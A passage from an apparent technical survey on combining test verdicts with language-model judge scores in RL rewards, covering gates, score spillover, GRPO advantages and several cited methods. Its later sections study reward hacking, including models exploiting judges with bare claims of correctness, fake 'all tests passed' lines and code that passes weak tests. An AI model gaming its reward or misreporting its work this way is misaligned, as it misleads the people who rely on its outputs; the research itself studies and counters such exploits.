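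Designers usually adopt these rules to stop a response from making up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a weighted sum allows this. *CARE* (2026) prevents it by multiplying the reward by 0 if a response breaks any of its rules against gaming the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more lenient, removing the whole reward if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Such rules also limit double-counting, because spillover can't further reduce a reward that is already zero.

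### Ranking responses that have passed

With a gate, every response whose quality score counts has passed its tests. Telling the judge "passed" about each of them gives it no way to tell them apart. If the label raises every score by the same amount d, the totals of two passing responses differ by

T₁ − T₂ = b(S₁ + d) − b(S₂ + d) = b(S₁ − S₂)

where b is the weight on quality. Disclosure changes neither their order nor the distance between them. It does widen the gap between passing and failing responses by bd, which is 0.05 in the example. That makes no difference to a team choosing the best response, but it would matter to one that accepts anything above 0.92.

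*Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains AI agents for education, combines a gate with a blind judge. If a program finds a critical violation, such as corrupted data, the reward is zero and the system skips the judge. Otherwise, the program's checks on the agent's tool use and the order of its steps supply 70% of the reward, and the judge supplies the other 30% without seeing the results of those checks. Blinding is still useful because responses that pass the gate can differ on the remaining checks. But the judge's rubric gives half its weight to correctness and a tenth to clarity, so clarity accounts for only 3% of the reward. Hiding the program's results cannot prevent the reward from counting correctness twice when the judge is told to score it.

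### Comparing responses during training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has a model write several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its simplest form, the advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the group's average reward.

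If every response in the group passed, uniform spillover adds the same amount to each reward and to the average, so the advantages stay the same. The same is true if every response failed. In a mixed group, the spillover remains. With a weighted sum and a share p of the responses passing, it changes the advantages by

bk(1 − p) for a passing response and −bkp for a failing one.

Suppose the program scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and two of eight versions of parse_date pass. With b = 0.4 and k = 0.25, each passing version's advantage rises by 0.075 and each failing version's falls by 0.025. Correctness already contributed 0.45 to a passing version's advantage, so it now contributes 0.525. A gate halves these changes because the judge's lower scores for failing versions no longer count.

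Many systems also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so spillover that widens the gap between passing and failing responses shrinks the differences in advantage that come from quality. Suppose two responses in a group pass and two fail, and each pair has one response with a readability of 0.8 and one with 0.4. Without spillover, the advantages of the two passing responses differ by 0.52. With k = 0.25, they differ by 0.45, even though disclosure raised both scores equally.

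Weng and colleagues leave out this division. They point out that it would exaggerate trivial differences by treating rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 much like rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Instead, they subtract the group's average and multiply by a fixed 6. In a small diagnostic comparison, training improved faster and reached a higher peak with this method. Uniform spillover would also not change the difference between two passing responses, even in a mixed group.

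Training cannot separate the scores once a system has added them together. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when GRPO receives a weighted sum, two responses with the same total get the same advantage, regardless of how much each grader contributed. *GDPO* (2026) therefore rescales each score separately within the group before adding them. This preserves more information but does not remove spillover from a mixed group. In the group of four above, the blind judge's rescaled scores would be 1 for both well-written versions and −1 for both badly written ones. With k = 0.25, the well-written version that failed drops to 0.32, and the badly written one that passed rises to −0.32.

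### Where the cancellation fails

All of this assumes that "passed" raises every score equally, which a real scale may not allow. If two working versions deserve 4.5 and 5 for readability and the judge adds half a point for passing, both get 5, the maximum. If nothing else separates them, training can no longer favor the better one. Earlier experiments on ratings without references found that scores often crowd near the top of the scale. Whole-number scores cause a similar problem, since an extra half point may raise one response to the next mark and leave another where it was.

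Disclosure can also affect some responses more than others. If a blind judge wrongly suspects a bug in one of two working responses, learning that both passed would raise only that response's score, making the scores more accurate. But a judge might relax its standards only for long, complicated code once it knows the code works. A designer can't tell which of these is happening from the average change in scores, so a test of disclosure should compare the judge's ranking of passing responses with a human ranking.

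### Keeping the model's scores within limits

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed a method called HERO that prevents a model's score from overruling a program's verdict. Their program checks final answers to mathematics problems. A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, scores each response without seeing the verdict. HERO separates the passing responses from the failing ones and rescales the model's scores within each set:

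x = (S − lowest S in the set) / (highest S in the set − lowest S in the set)

Passing responses receive a reward of 1 − β + 2βx, and failing ones receive −α + 2αx. When α and β are both 0.05, rewards range from 0.95 to 1.05 for passing responses and from −0.05 to 0.05 for failing ones.

x stays the same if every passing score rises by the same amount or every failing score falls by the same amount. HERO's rescaling would therefore cancel uniform spillover even in a mixed group, where subtracting the overall average does not. But it also magnifies small differences. If a group's only two passing responses score 4.0 and 4.1, they receive 0.95 and 1.05, just as they would if they had scored 1 and 5. If disclosure affects the two scores slightly differently, that could decide which response gets the highest reward. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the model's scores vary widely.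 Spillover would widen the spread in mixed groups, so it could still have an effect by giving those prompts more weight.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table shows the average percentage of problems the trained model solved across four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the percentage it solved on HardVerify-Math, whose answers are hard to check by rule.

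| Reward | Easily checked answers | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Program only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weightings | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without extra weight for varied prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum was barely better than the program alone, while HERO's separate ranges added much more. *G3PO* (2026) also reports that a method that puts correctness first and a model's score for the reasoning second beat the strongest weighted sum, by 1.5 to 4.2 points on every benchmark. In *VeriGate* (2026), mixing the program's verdict into the score for every step of reasoning also worked less well than a gate.

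These comparisons support putting the two scores in order of priority, but they do not show that spillover made the weighted sums perform worse, because none of them varied whether the scoring model knew the verdict. HERO's reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its score is largely another estimate of correctness. When Tao and colleagues compared its scores with the program's verdicts in one batch of responses, it scored a passing response above a failing one about 79% of the time on average. An ordinary readability judge's scores should correlate much less with the verdict.

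### Adding tests to a prediction of the tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) deliberately count correctness twice in *SWE-RM*. Their reward model reads the full record of a coding agent's work and its final patch, then estimates the probability that the agent solved the issue. The model does not see the official test result, although the record may include tests that the agent ran itself. But it was trained on about 100,000 such records labelled by whether the patch passed the official tests, so it predicts the official test result.

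In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues add this probability to 1 if the tests pass, to 0 if they fail and to −0.5 if the agent does not finish. A failing patch can therefore never score above a passing one. The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other coding benchmarks.

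A perfect predictor of the test verdict would have added nothing, because every finished patch would score 2 or 0 instead of 1 or 0, and dividing by the standard deviation would remove the difference. The benefit must come from cases in which the probability separates patches with the same verdict, perhaps because the tests missed something. Training also depends heavily on the quality of those probabilities. Two versions of the reward model were almost equally good at picking the best of several patches, but training with the first improved steadily and training with the second collapsed. The second was worse at separating good patches from bad ones across the whole range, and its probabilities matched the actual success rate less closely.

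SWE-RM's gains are a reason to use a second estimate of correctness when tests are unreliable. They provide little evidence about readability, which the model was never trained to score.

### Three scores in one average

Weng and colleagues average scores from three sources. For a prompt with requirements that code can check, the reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

where s_r is a model's score on a rubric written for the prompt, s_c is the share of code checks that the response passes, and s_g is a model's overall score. The system computes each score separately, and neither model score uses the code's results. When ranking responses, α is 1 and each score has a third of the weight. During training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, because overall impressions become less useful as the responses grow more alike.

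Adding the code checks to the two model scores raised the trained model's average over three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9. Weng and colleagues also examined 100 prompts whose responses differed in how many checkable requirements they met. They scored 16 responses to each prompt ten times, with and without the code checks.

| Measure | Without code checks | With code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked response meets every checkable requirement | 48.0% | 69.5% |
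| Response that meets fewer requirements ranks above one that meets more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
| Advantage changes between positive and negative on rescoring | 18.6% | 11.8% |

The code checks made the ranking more stable and more faithful to the requirements, but averaging the two scores still lets a well-written response outrank one that follows its instructions better. This happened in 3.1% of comparisons. Double-counting is also possible, even though the judge does not see the code's results. The rubric and the code checks come from the same prompt, so a word limit could appear in each, and a response that ignored it might lose marks once in the code checks and again for overall quality. Weng and colleagues did not test how often this happens, or whether showing the judge the code's results would change its scores.

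### Caps and products in Cowork-Gym

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *Cowork-Gym*, a set of 64,888 simulated work tasks for training AI agents, each with code checks and a language-model judge. The judge scores criteria such as semantic correctness and coverage, using a rubric that draws on a reference answer. The paper does not describe any step in which the judge sees the results of the code checks.

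The task's own scoring system adds the results with weights and limits the maximum score if the agent breaks a "red-line" constraint. For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean:

R = sᵘ × c¹⁻ᵘ

Here, s is the code's score, c is the judge's score, and u is the weight on the code. If either score is zero, the reward is zero. The formula also penalises uneven results more than a sum does. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

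This gives only limited protection against double-counting. The faulty parse_date passes nineteen of twenty tests, so its code score is 0.95, far from zero. With u = 0.6 and the readability scores from the earlier table, informing the judge would increase the repaired version's lead from 0.03 to 0.14, slightly more than with the weighted sum. Uniform spillover also no longer cancels exactly among passing responses. With equal weights and a code score of 1, raising the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward by 0.13, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by 0.05, though the order of the responses stays the same.

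Zou and colleagues did not compare the geometric mean with any other rule. Their trained models beat the originals by 4.1 to 8.7 points on average across six benchmarks, but those gains also reflect the new tasks and an earlier stage of training on example solutions.

### When training exploits the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to raise those scores without improving its work. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how adding the judge's score to the program's score can encourage this. If a judge with a weight of 0.5 gives 0.4 to an output that the program found completely broken, the output still receives 0.2. Training then reinforces that output if its group's average is below 0.2. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero in such cases, or using it only to break ties among outputs that passed.

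Training on a model's score alone can raise that score while accuracy collapses. In one of Tao and colleagues' runs on hard-to-check problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. Their judges compared a response with a reference answer and were the only source of reward. Some accepted responses containing no mathematics at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty response by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure:

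exposure = share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers first taught it to produce them occasionally. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The pattern the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. A small weakness in the judge that the model finds constantly may therefore do more harm than a large one it rarely finds.

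Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. When most responses in a group fail, an accepted fake receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. When a rule blocked one pattern, the model switched to another. The experiments used one small model and known patterns, so larger models may find others.

A gate based on a sound check of the final answer would have given these empty responses no reward. Once a response has passed, though, the gate does nothing to stop it from inflating its quality score. If all eight versions of parse_date pass, the judge's score is the only part of the reward that varies, so it alone determines which versions training encourages. A model might learn to add comments praising its own code, or a line claiming that every test passed. A blind judge could mistake that line for evidence and give the code a higher readability score. Telling the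 judge the real verdict would expose false claims, but it would not discourage the line in responses that passed, where the claim is true. An approach based on Lyu and colleagues' method would be to count how often the model writes such lines before training starts and measure how much they raise the judge's scores.

Models can also exploit the program by meeting its formal requirements with poor work. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) addresses this with a gate in the other direction. A reward model scores each response, and the system penalises any that passes the checks but scores below the average score of eight responses from a larger model to the same prompt. Of the combinations tested, this one gave the strongest and most consistent gains on a Russian instruction-following benchmark.

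### When the tests are wrong

A gate makes the result depend heavily on the tests. Suppose a correct version of parse_date fails one test because the test requires an error message that the user never asked for. With a weighted sum and a blind judge, this faulty test lowers the combined score by 0.03. With an informed judge, the drop is 0.13, because the judge also lowers the readability score. With a gate, the drop is at least 0.33, whatever score the judge gives.

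Answer checkers can reject many correct answers. Tao and colleagues tried two versions of a popular checker on 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats. The two versions almost never accepted a wrong answer, but one accepted only 68.4% of the correct answers and the other only 38.6%. If a checker wrongly fails every response in a group, a strict gate gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. HERO still ranks them, which may explain why its scores for failing responses mattered so much. Training that ranked only the failing responses and gave every passing response the same reward reached 68.4% on HardVerify-Math. But HERO can't fully correct the checker, because its limits keep the reward for a right answer marked wrong far below the reward for any answer marked right.

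A designer can reduce the damage by using only checks that rarely fail good work as gates. *Learning What to Change* does this by setting the reward to zero only for critical violations and lowering it gradually for lesser failures. Tests that a language model writes for the occasion, like those in Guo and colleagues' experiment, make poor gates because they sometimes reject good work.

When incorrect code passes the tests, the gate still adds its full quality score. In training, if one response in a group of eight passes by exploiting a weak test and the others fail, the formula that Lyu and colleagues use for accepted responses gives it an advantage of about 2.5, compared with 0.9 if half the group had passed. A judge told that the code passed may stop checking for the fault. A blind judge might still find it, but a readability score is the wrong place to record it. The system could ask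 a separate blind judge whether the code is correct, leave that judgment out of the reward, and have a person review any disagreement with the tests.
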